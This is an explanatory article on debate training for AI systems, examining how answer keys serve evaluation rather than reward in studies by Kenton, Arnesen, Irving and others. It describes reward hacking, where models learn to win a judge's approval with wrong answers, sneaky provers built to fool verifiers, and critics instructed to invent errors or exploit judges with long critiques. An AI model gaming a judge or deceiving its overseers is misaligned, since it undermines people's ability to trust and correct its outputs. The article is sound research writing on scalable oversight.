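# Debate training that uses the answer key for evaluation, not for reward

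## How are debaters trained, and what does the answer key do?

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably check. Two copies of a model argue over an answer before a judge, who may be a person or another model, and each is trained to win the verdict. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, so a model that learns to win will also learn to answer truthfully. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in 2018. Researchers at New York University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since used it to train language models.

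Debate researchers run experiments on questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics or multiple-choice questions about a short story. A dataset's list of reference answers is its answer key. In debate training, the judge's verdict sets the reward, and researchers use the key afterwards to count how many answers and verdicts were right. They keep the key out of the reward because they want the method to work on questions that have no key. It is less clear whether known answers still influence training in other ways, and what could replace the key for detecting when training starts to favour convincing falsehoods.

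### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks by how a human can supervise them. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, for instance by labelling an image. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance, such as a robot doing a backflip. Harder still are tasks where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to assess that criticism or the reply to it. Debate lets the two systems continue the exchange until they reach a claim simple enough for the human judge to settle.

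In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped there. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objections through a very large tree of possible arguments, leaving out others such as the beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If both sides play well, that one line is evidence about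 the whole tree, since a debater with a stronger objection would have used it.

The argument depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, although they also prove results about what ideal play could achieve. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, soon asked whether the claim holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check.

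### Where the reward comes from

Researchers train debaters by reinforcement learning. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes the procedure. A program draws a question and has the model write several answers. A scorer then gives each answer a number, the reward, and the program adjusts the model's weights (the parameters that determine its output) to make highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The program repeats this over many questions. The procedure does not specify what the scorer is.

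The answer key itself can be the scorer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a fixed reward if a checker finds its answer correct and nothing otherwise. This answer-key reward works only where a checker exists.

When there is no answer key, a language model can act as the judge. In judge-only training, one model writes an answer, and its reward depends on whether the judge accepts it. Most papers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its weakness is that convincing the judge may be easier than being right.

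Debate training keeps the judge and adds an opponent, normally the same model under a different prompt. This arrangement, called self-play, had earlier produced very strong programs for Go and chess. Irving and colleagues liked it partly because, as one side improves, the other faces a harder task and has to improve too.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of training on the same mathematics problems. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. Judge-only training was the baseline, and answer-key reward gave a rough upper limit on what a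 judge could achieve.

In their debate, a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. This differs from the 2018 game, in which both sides propose answers, but the two sides still have a conflict of interest.

### One question through a training step

A problem from the published transcripts shows what happens in a single step. A boss gives a secretary letters numbered 1 to 9 to type, one at a time, putting each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 has already been typed. In how many different orders might the remaining letters be typed after lunch?

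In judge-only training, the model answered 128, and the judge accepted it. The model reasoned that any of the 2⁷ subsets of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, and that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. The correct answer is 704. Letter 9 may already be typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has worked through part of the pile, so a pile of *k* older letters allows *k* + 2 orders instead of one.

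Suppose the same answer comes up in debate training. The critique and vote count below are invented, but the rules come from Kenton and colleagues. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a visible solution ending in 128. The critic sees the question and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a short objection, for example that letter 9 need not arrive first thing after lunch. The judge reads the question, the solution and the objection. It is told to decide for the proposer if the final answer is correct and for the critic if it is not.

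A language model can give different verdicts on the same text, so the program samples the judge eight times. Six verdicts favor the proposer and two favor the critic, so the proposer's reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the critic's is 0.25. The only other reward terms are penalties for form. Critiques lose reward in proportion to how far they exceed a word limit, and either player gets a negative reward if its private reasoning is badly formatted. No part of the reward depends on whether 128 is correct.

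The program then updates the model. For each question, it picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, plays each through to a verdict, and trains the model on that turn alone. If it picked the proposer's turn here, it would sample several solutions to the letters problem. One might reach 704 by a longer argument that the judge found hard to follow, and earn a reward of 0.5. Algorithms of this kind commonly measure each reward against the average for the same question. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm and do not give its formula, but the common rule would make the solution ending in 128 more likely and the one ending in 704 less likely.

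Meanwhile, a checker compares the proposer's final answer, 128, with the reference answer, 704, and logs it as wrong. This result does not affect the weights. If the answer key had determined the reward, the first solution would have received 0 and the second 1, and the update would have gone in the opposite direction.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that they use the critic to make the training signal accurate and keep only the proposer's first turn at deployment. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's answers are correct.

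### Why researchers use questions that have a key

Kenton and colleagues intend debate training for tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research, and questions that depend on value judgements. On these tasks they would have had no precise way to find out whether debate helped, so they chose a subject where answers are easy to check and left the answer key out of the reward, as if checking were impossible. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that they worked on competition mathematics largely for this reason. Kenton and colleagues agree that nobody would train this way just to make a model better at mathematics, since one can train directly on reliable answers where they exist.

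Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the same choice in a study of judging without training. They picked programming problems and logic puzzles so they could check the judge's verdicts against the correct answers. This check is needed because answers that exploit a judge can be hard to spot. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of judge-only training on school mathematics, found that these answers were ordinary wrong solutions with no strange text in them.

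The 2018 paper had already separated the judge's signal from the truth. Its one experiment with models used images of handwritten digits and a judge trained beforehand to recognise a digit from a few pixels. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed during the game because, they wrote, training it together with the debaters "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", which debate is meant to do without.

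In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. They reported win rate against other checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), which measures how well a model pursues its reward. They also reported judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge puts more than half its confidence on the correct answer, which shows whether pursuing that reward leads to true verdicts. They did not train the debaters to raise judge accuracy, so an increase could count as evidence about the method.

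Kenton and colleagues also trained on only half of their problems and used scores on the other half to check whether improvements carried over to new problems. The answer key covers only final answers, so a proposer can be marked correct despite faulty reasoning.

### Comparing verdicts with the key

Once a log holds both the judge's verdict and the checker's result, every answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is correct and whether the judge accepted it. For example, a judge that gives one verdict on each of 100 answers, 70 of them correct, might accept 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones.

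| | Answer matches the key | Answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 63 (true positives, TP) | 9 (false positives, FP) |
| Judge rejects | 7 (false negatives, FN) | 21 (true negatives, TN) |

The proposer's average reward is the share of its answers that the judge accepts, 72 out of 100, or 0.72. Calculating it takes only the top row total, which is available without the answer key. Everything else in the table needs the key. The proposer's accuracy is 70%. The judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct answers, a true acceptance rate of 90%, and 9 of the 30 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 30%.

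Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This seems roughly right, but less so where the program compares answers to the same question with each other, because a rejected correct answer then loses ground to an accepted wrong one, as the correct answer 704 did to the wrong answer 128.

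A single figure for the quality of the verdicts is useful when researchers want to follow it through a whole run. The obvious candidate is judge accuracy, here 63 + 21 = 84%. It can mislead when most answers are correct, because a judge that accepts everything then scores well without telling good answers from bad. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

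MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, to 1, where every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when the results are good in all four groups. For the 100 answers, the numerator is 63 × 21 − 9 × 7 = 1,260 and the denominator is √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), about 2,058, so the MCC is about 0.61.

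Two more invented batches of 100 answers show how little the reward reveals about the other columns.

| Batch | Correct answers | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Reward | False acceptance rate | Judge accuracy | Judge MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 30% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Second | 60 | 54 | 18 | 0.72 | 45% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Third | 70 | 63 | 27 | 0.90 | 90% | 66% | 0 |

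If a model moved from the first batch to the second during training, its reward would stay at 0.72 while it answered ten more questions wrongly and the judge accepted twice as many wrong answers. Moving from the first batch to the third would raise the reward by a quarter, which would look like clear progress, but the judge would accept nine in ten answers whether they were right or wrong. Both moves are examples of drift, a change during training in which the reward rises or stays the same while answers or verdicts become less accurate.

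Drift can also come from the critic. If the critic learns to talk the judge out of correct answers, the proposer's reward falls, and so does judge MCC. Kenton and colleagues accordingly define reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, as a decline in judge MCC over training. The critic's reward doesn't help detect drift because, penalties aside, it is always one minus the proposer's reward. It is therefore 0.28 in both the first batch and the second.

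## Is the method already label-free?

Several researchers say that the training signal, at least, is label-free. Arnesen and colleagues write that their judge became more accurate "without the requirement of a ground truth supervision signal", where ground truth means answers known to be correct. Kenton and colleagues write that they "deliberately do not use" such labels in training, except in the comparison run with answer-key reward. They contrast debate with other kinds of self-play, in which a model earns its reward by matching reference answers or by winning a game whose rules determine the result. They think a judge's verdict could serve as the reward on many more tasks, although it is easier to exploit.

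These statements are accurate about the reward. If someone scrambled the answer key before a debate run, pairing each problem with the answer to another, the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debates would give the same verdicts, because it never sees the key. Apart from random variation, training would change the model's weights in the same way. Only the logged accuracy would become meaningless. Under answer-key reward, the scrambled key would ruin training, because correct answers would almost never earn reward.

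But "label-free" can mean more than this. A method has a label-free reward if no known answers enter the reward. It has label-free training if, in addition, no known answers went into the tasks, the judge or the starting model. The whole method is label-free if its developers also choose the protocol, settings and checkpoint without known answers. The stricter senses matter because, if an answer key helped to build the debates or pick the settings, a developer working on questions with no known answers has to find a substitute for the key or do without it.

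Both studies used a label-free reward. Arnesen and colleagues' training was not label-free, because the answer key determined which debates took place. Kenton and colleagues' training may have been, depending on how Google trained the two models they started with. Neither team's method was label-free, although Arnesen and colleagues chose some settings in a way that needs no key.

### Rewards that do use the key

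Some training methods resemble debate but use known answers to set the reward. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models in three roles. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect ones that fool it. The training cycle then repeats.

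As in debate, a weaker model decides, and another model tries to mislead it. But scrambling the key would break every part of this method, because the verifier needs examples marked right or wrong and each prover's reward depends on whether its solution is correct. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time limits became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues want the reasoning of strong models to be easy enough to check that people can supervise them, so the method uses known answers in training to make later checking easier. Kenton and colleagues never update the judge in their debates, so it gets no such help.

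*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "debate" for something further removed. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. The program picks two of them, in one version the two most common, and the model reads both before writing new answers. Every answer, old or new, earns +1 if it matches the reference answer and −1 otherwise. There is no judge, and neither side wins at the other's expense.

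The program also uses the key to select training data, dropping any problem on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong. The model would learn nothing from such a problem, because every answer would earn the problem's average reward. A run with a judge could filter without a key by dropping problems on which every answer gets the same verdict, but that would remove a different set of problems.

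Kenton and colleagues tried using the answer key in the critic's reward, which had levelled off early in their main runs, to find out whether the model could criticize better. They took solutions from a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained only the critic. In one version, the critic classifies the solution and earns a reward when its assessment matches the key. In the other, it writes for the usual frozen judge and earns a reward when the judge reaches the correct verdict. The secretary's letters problem, where 128 is wrong and 704 is right, shows how these incentives differ from those in debate training.

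| Training scheme | What earns the critic a reward if the answer is 128 (wrong) | What earns the critic a reward if the answer is 704 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate training | The judge rejects it | The judge rejects it |
| Critic as classifier | The critic calls it wrong | The critic calls it correct |
| Critic persuading the judge | The judge rejects it | The judge accepts it |

The classifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, including on problems outside its training set, but the critic that had to persuade the judge improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its first assessment. They leave the cause to future work and warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable because the tasks differ.

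Even so, the critic made slow progress under a reward that always favoured the true verdict, which suggests that a developer would gain less than one might expect by adding known answers to the critic's reward while leaving the judge alone. In ordinary debate training, the critic gains from a rejection whether or not the proposer is right. Any incentive toward the truth then has to come through the judge and the way the researchers set up the debates, and known answers may have influenced both.

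### How the key shaped Arnesen and colleagues' debates

Arnesen and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. On each question, one debater defended the answer listed as correct in the key, and the other defended the "best distractor", the wrong answer that annotators had marked as most tempting.

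Exactly one side of every debate was therefore right. Scrambling the key would have changed which answers the debaters defended, and many debates would have been between two wrong answers. Two options picked at random from four, only one of which is correct, are both wrong half the time, and no verdict in those debates can be correct. On a question without a key, a developer would need another source of candidate answers, such as the model's own guesses, and could not be sure that the right answer was among them.

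The key did not favour the correct side during training, however. The model argued both sides of all 1,252 training questions, and the algorithm only compared speeches for the same side. At each of a debater's turns, the program sampled two speeches and played the debate out from each. It then recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaging where a speech led to more than one ending. If the two confidences were C₀ and C₁, the algorithm trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

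P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ is a constant that Arnesen and colleagues set to 7 for debate. For example, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give a probability of 0.67. The correct answer does not appear in the formula, and a speech for the true answer is never compared directly with a speech for the false one.

Before self-play, Arnesen and colleagues trained the debater to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates, 564 by people and the rest by GPT-4 Turbo. In those debates, too, one side defended the correct answer. The speeches mainly taught the model a style of argument, and because they came from both sides, they probably taught it little about which answers were true. A developer without an answer key could collect similar speeches.

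It is harder to say whether the judge is label-free. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, before any tuning, agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time, even though the debater had the correct answer only half the time. They fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts, using the verdicts and confidence ratings that human judges had given in the earlier experiments. The human judges had not seen the answer key, and Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about one in ten of their verdicts may be wrong.

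It is debatable whether such verdicts count as known answers. Debate always requires a human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, and people can judge questions that have no answer key. But the human judges in those experiments chose between a correct answer and one wrong one, and debaters could quote the evidence from a text. On harder questions their verdicts might be much less reliable, and it would be hard to measure by how much. The correction for excessive agreement also relied on the key. Arnesen and colleagues wanted the judge to start from a 50% chance that a lone debater was right, and they knew this figure because they had assigned the correct answers themselves.

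The choice of debate format also relied on answer keys. Arnesen and colleagues hid the story from the judge so that the judge would need the debate to answer the question. They took this arrangement from earlier experiments with human debaters, which found that debate helped. Other experiments, which let the judge read the story for a short time, found no benefit. In both cases, researchers needed the answer key to tell whether debate helped. Anyone who now adopts the successful format benefits from those known answers, even if they have none of their own.

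### What the mathematics models already knew

Kenton and colleagues' debates do not need a list of candidate answers, since the proposer produces its own. But the prompt in their dataset includes the sentence "All questions are solvable", which the researchers can promise because each problem comes with a reference answer. They could not promise this for an open research question, where the right response may be that the question has no answer yet or rests on a mistake.

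Known answers may also have shaped the models. The judge is a publicly available model, and the debater had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Kenton and colleagues do not say whether this earlier training included mathematics problems with known answers. It would be surprising if none of it did, because Liu and colleagues describe answer-key reward as crucial to the reasoning abilities of recent language models.

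The judge's earlier training matters because the judge can use its own mathematical ability. It can solve about two thirds of the problems, which gives it a rough answer key. Suppose it ignored the debate, tried each problem itself and accepted the proposer's answer only when it matched the judge's own. Suppose also that the proposer is right on 70 problems out of 100, that the judge is as likely to solve those as any others, and that the two models never give the same wrong answer. The judge would accept about 47 of the 70 correct answers and reject all 30 wrong ones. Its MCC would be about 0.6 without any help from the critic.

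A judge working this way would accept some wrong answers because it had made the same mistake as the proposer. Shared mistakes seem likely with two Gemini models, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the debater have similar architectures and training data. The instructions still push the judge toward solving problems itself. It has to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, so when it finds a flaw in a solution, it may need to work out the correct answer to know whether the flaw affected the result.

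Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its response under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems unaided. Its verdicts deteriorated more during training than the unweakened judge's, although a rebuttal by the proposer made up for part of the loss. The reward's accuracy therefore seems to come at least partly from the judge's own competence and partly from the debate.

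A developer can use a competent model with general training in mathematics to judge problems that have no answer key. Whether this counts as label-free training is partly a matter of definition. How well it works in practice depends on how far the judge's competence extends, and the judge may have learned very little in subjects that had no reliable answers to train on.

### How researchers choose the protocol and settings

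Researchers usually compare several setups before the runs they publish, and Arnesen and colleagues used win rate for several of these comparisons. To choose how to turn the judge's confidence C into a reward, they tried C itself, its logarithm, and its log-odds, log(C/(1 − C)). They also tried the standard version of their algorithm, which records only which of two speeches did better.

These options give different weight to the same change in confidence. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 with C itself, about five times as much with the logarithm, and about one and a half times as much with the log-odds. Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of training with each option and had the resulting models debate each other. The logarithm model won 41% of the time against the model trained on C, and the log-odds model won 42%, so they kept C. They later lowered the learning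 rate, which controls how much the model's weights change at each step, because that also produced a model that won more often.

Matches between models require only a judge, so a developer could make the same choices on questions without a key. But training already maximises the judge's approval, and a setting that helps a model fool the judge will also make it win more often, so the developer will pick that setting. Arnesen and colleagues' lone debaters show how this could go wrong. They learned to convince the judge about half the time, up from 36%, while the judge became no more accurate. Win rate was a reasonable guide for debate only because judge accuracy rose with it, which Arnesen and colleagues knew from the key.

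Arcadia Alignment relied more heavily on known answers in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The team simulated training without updating any weights. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored each solution with each of its critiques. The team then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it favoured the solutions that scored well against the critic. Only the judge's scores determine which solutions are favoured, as they would with a label-free reward.

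But the team used the key to select the problems. It kept only those that the proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had solved in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% and at most 60%). The filter was meant to leave room for improvement, but it also ensures that the model can produce a correct solution. If all 50 solutions to a problem are wrong, the judge can only pick the most convincing wrong one, and nobody could identify and remove such problems without a key. Arcadia Alignment saw broadly the same pattern when it repeated the analysis on 30 randomly chosen problems, but these were still problems that the model solved only some of the time, so this check also required a key.

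Arcadia Alignment intends to use simulations like this to compare protocols before any full training run, mainly by the proposer's accuracy. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but it means that the choice of protocol depends on an answer key.

Prompts can come to depend on known answers in the same way. Before training, a team might run debates on problems with an answer key, check how closely the proposer's reward follows its accuracy, and rewrite the prompts until the two agree. The training reward would be label-free, but the team would have needed labels to find the prompts.

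Kenton and colleagues used both kinds of signal. They introduced word limits after critics began to win almost every debate with very long critiques, a problem visible without a key. They judged most of the alternatives by accuracy and judge MCC. Showing the judge two solutions side by side and asking for the better one did worse than judge-only training, and so did having the proposer write its solution as short numbered steps. Debates that allowed draws or used a critic that did not learn did no better than judge-only training.

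Some of these failures would have been hard to spot without the answer key. When the judge compares two solutions, one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the average reward stays at one half however good or bad the solutions are. Checking against the key showed that the model was learning to please the judge faster than it did in judge-only training, without getting better at mathematics.

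The remaining choices may have mattered less. Kenton and colleagues combined debate runs with three different word limits and one run with a different prompt, after checking that the individual runs behaved similarly. They also found that, after training, critics told to be honest were as adversarial as critics told to make the strongest case against the proposer. If several settings lead to about the same result, the choice among them matters little. But a developer still has to recognise which versions failed.

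| Study | Choice | Signal used | Key needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Which two answers to debate | Reference answer and best distractor | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | How to tune the judge | Human verdicts, about 10% possibly wrong | No, but people had to supply verdicts |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Form of the reward | Win rate between trained models | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Learning rate in the second round | Win rate between trained models | No |
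| Arcadia Alignment | Which problems to include | Share of the model's attempts that were correct | Yes |
| Arcadia Alignment | Which protocols to take into training (planned) | Proposer accuracy in simulated training | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Word limit for critics | Critic's win rate and length of critiques | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Debate over other ways of using a judge | Accuracy and judge MCC | Yes |
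| Kenton and colleagues | Whether to add a rebuttal | Accuracy and judge MCC | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Checkpoint for comparing peak accuracy | Accuracy on validation problems | Yes |

### Model selection as part of the method

Semi-supervised learning has had the same difficulty. Researchers train a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones to save on labels, but they commonly choose settings on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver et al., 2018) examines what happens when the labels for tuning are scarce as well. With a validation set as large as the labelled training set, Oliver and colleagues could see some differences between algorithms. With one a tenth of that size, which they considered realistic, they could not tell the algorithms apart.

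Sampling error explains much of this. A standard bound gives the number of examples that is enough to be 95% sure that a measured error rate lies within ε of the true one:

n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

The formula gives an n of about 18,400 for a margin of one percentage point and about 4,600 for a margin of two. Oliver and colleagues use 20,000 for the one-point margin, yet the algorithms they compared often differed by a point or less. Kenton and colleagues' debate runs beat judge-only training by about two points in peak accuracy, so a developer could need thousands of problems with trusted answers to confirm that debate was the better choice on a new subject.

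Smaller sets can still be useful for tuning. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023), researchers tuned algorithms on four sets of medical images, using validation sets of realistic size. Performance improved substantially during tuning, on both the validation set and separate test data. They concluded that tuning a chosen algorithm on limited labels is likely to be better than not tuning it. This fits with the earlier result, because a poor setting can reduce performance by much more than the difference between two good algorithms. In debate, a modest number of known answers might be enough to identify a protocol that fails badly, but not to show which of two working protocols is better.

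Domain generalization is a closer parallel. Researchers train a model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and want it to work on a new source they have no data from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write that an algorithm without a strategy for choosing its settings and checkpoints "remains incomplete", and recommend that whoever proposes an algorithm also specify that strategy. Researchers can evaluate an incomplete algorithm by choosing its settings on the test data, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection. They note that in practice, anyone who had this data could train on it. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about the answer key.

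Oracle selection, which uses the test data to choose a method's settings, can account for much of the method's apparent success. Several methods seemed to help models ignore colour in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the right label. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of the improvement disappeared when researchers could no longer choose settings this way. The paper considers two more realistic strategies: selecting settings on held-out data from the training sources, and reserving a separate source for selection.

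Debate researchers have similar options. Choosing a protocol by win rate resembles selection on the training sources. It requires nothing new but may be a poor guide to the result that matters. Choosing a protocol on competition mathematics and then using it on open research questions resembles selection on a separate source, and works only if the protocols that keep verdicts accurate in mathematics also do so elsewhere. Most of the choices in the table that needed a key are closer to oracle selection, because the researchers made them using known answers to the same kind of question on which they reported results.

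A stricter experiment would count these choices as part of the method. A team could fix the protocol, prompts, settings and stopping rule on one subject, then train once on another subject without looking at its answer key until the run was over. If debate still did better than judge-only training, this would be evidence that the whole method, not only its reward, works without a key. Kenton and colleagues' validation problems don't provide this test because they come from the same pool as the training problems. Arnesen and colleagues' use of win rate partly meets this standard, but their debates still needed the key to supply the correct answer.

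## What has the answer key shown in debate training runs so far?

Models trained to win debates usually win more of them, and researchers can use the answer key to check whether anything else improved. They have published only a few debate training runs, the earliest on reading questions and the later ones on mathematics.

### Reading questions

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the earliest of these runs in a 2023 research update from Anthropic. The task was the one Arnesen and colleagues later used, with the story hidden from the judge. But each debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's.

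As training went on, the debaters won more often against earlier checkpoints, and the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The accuracy gain is poor evidence for a label-free reward, because Radhakrishnan was training the judge on the correct answers at the same time. Every version of the judge faced the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, so the improvement must have come from the judge. Another judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the main judge had apparently learned to read arguments better, not to guess answers.

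Radhakrishnan also checked whether the same version of the judge became more accurate when the debaters were stronger, and found no strong effect. Arnesen and colleagues treat this as a failure to replicate the promised benefit of debate. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably not capable enough. A test on 500 questions could also easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

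Arnesen and colleagues found an effect of about that size. On 433 test questions, their judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before self-play. They did not update the judge during the debates, so any gain had to come from the debaters, which were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Over training, the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%. Training debaters to argue without an opponent brought no such gain in judge accuracy.

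Arnesen and colleagues report that the chance of seeing such a gain by luck is below one in a million (p < 10⁻⁶), which seems too strong for 433 questions. A four-point gain is about 17 questions. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, a standard test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The calculation therefore probably counts several debates on each question. If so, the p-value overstates how sure anyone can be that the gain carries over to new questions, though the gain may well be real.

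They also tried to find out why debate gave better verdicts than a lone debater. They took the model trained to argue alone, had it argue for each answer separately, and combined the results in different ways.

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy across all checkpoints |
|---|---|
| One speaker arguing for one answer | 68% |
| One speaker for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
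| One speaker for each answer, shown together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows come from the judge hearing both sides, without any reply from either. Verdicts were as accurate after a single round of speeches, when neither side could respond, as after two rounds. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. Their result supports training with an opponent, but it leaves open whether refutation helps on questions the judge cannot settle by comparing quotations.

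### Contest mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on a harder task and measured the proposer's answers as well as the judge's verdicts. The math problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students.

In judge-only training, the reward kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell, and judge MCC declined steadily. In debate training, the reward rose less, judge MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Judge-only training would have looked more successful to someone who could see only the reward.

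| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer-key reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

At its peak, debate training closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between judge-only training and answer-key reward, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has a higher peak than judge-only training at 99.9%, but they warn that this is too confident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider debate's stable accuracy after the peak more important than the 2.1-point gain. The evidence for that stability also looks stronger, because accuracy moved in different directions in the two kinds of run.

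Slower learning might account for some of this stability, since a run that learns more slowly might take longer to start exploiting the judge. To keep the two players in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. But debate reached a higher accuracy, so it was not merely learning more slowly. Matches between checkpoints also suggest that both players had stopped improving consistently by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held after that. Still, the three judge-only runs differed only in random seed, so none shows what a lower learning rate would have done without a critic.

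Kenton and colleagues repeated judge-only training and answer-key reward on a fifth of the problems. With answer-key reward, the model scored better on the training problems but worse on new ones, the usual sign of memorising. With judge-only training, the gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones grew much less. They suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a trick that earns reward from the judge on a few training problems will easily carry over to others, and a high reward on new problems is not evidence that the answers are right.

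The protocols differed more clearly in the runs with the weakened judge. Judge MCC fell most in judge-only training, less with a critic, and least when the proposer could also rebut the critique. Accuracy on new problems was also lowest in judge-only training and highest with the rebuttal. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts were worse from the start but deteriorated at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a worse judge also slows learning. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

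In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to work out the right answer in private and then argue convincingly for a wrong one. Accuracy began much lower than usual but rose to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. They explain that solving the problem properly was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge, so the proposer learned to ignore the instruction. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to steer the judge toward the wrong verdict. This critic kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit of deception that a model acquired in earlier training.

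All of these debate results depend on the word limits for critiques. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that without the limits the proposer's accuracy collapsed, ending lower than it started. They now expect current models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Their main runs are therefore evidence about a debate that its designers had already balanced.

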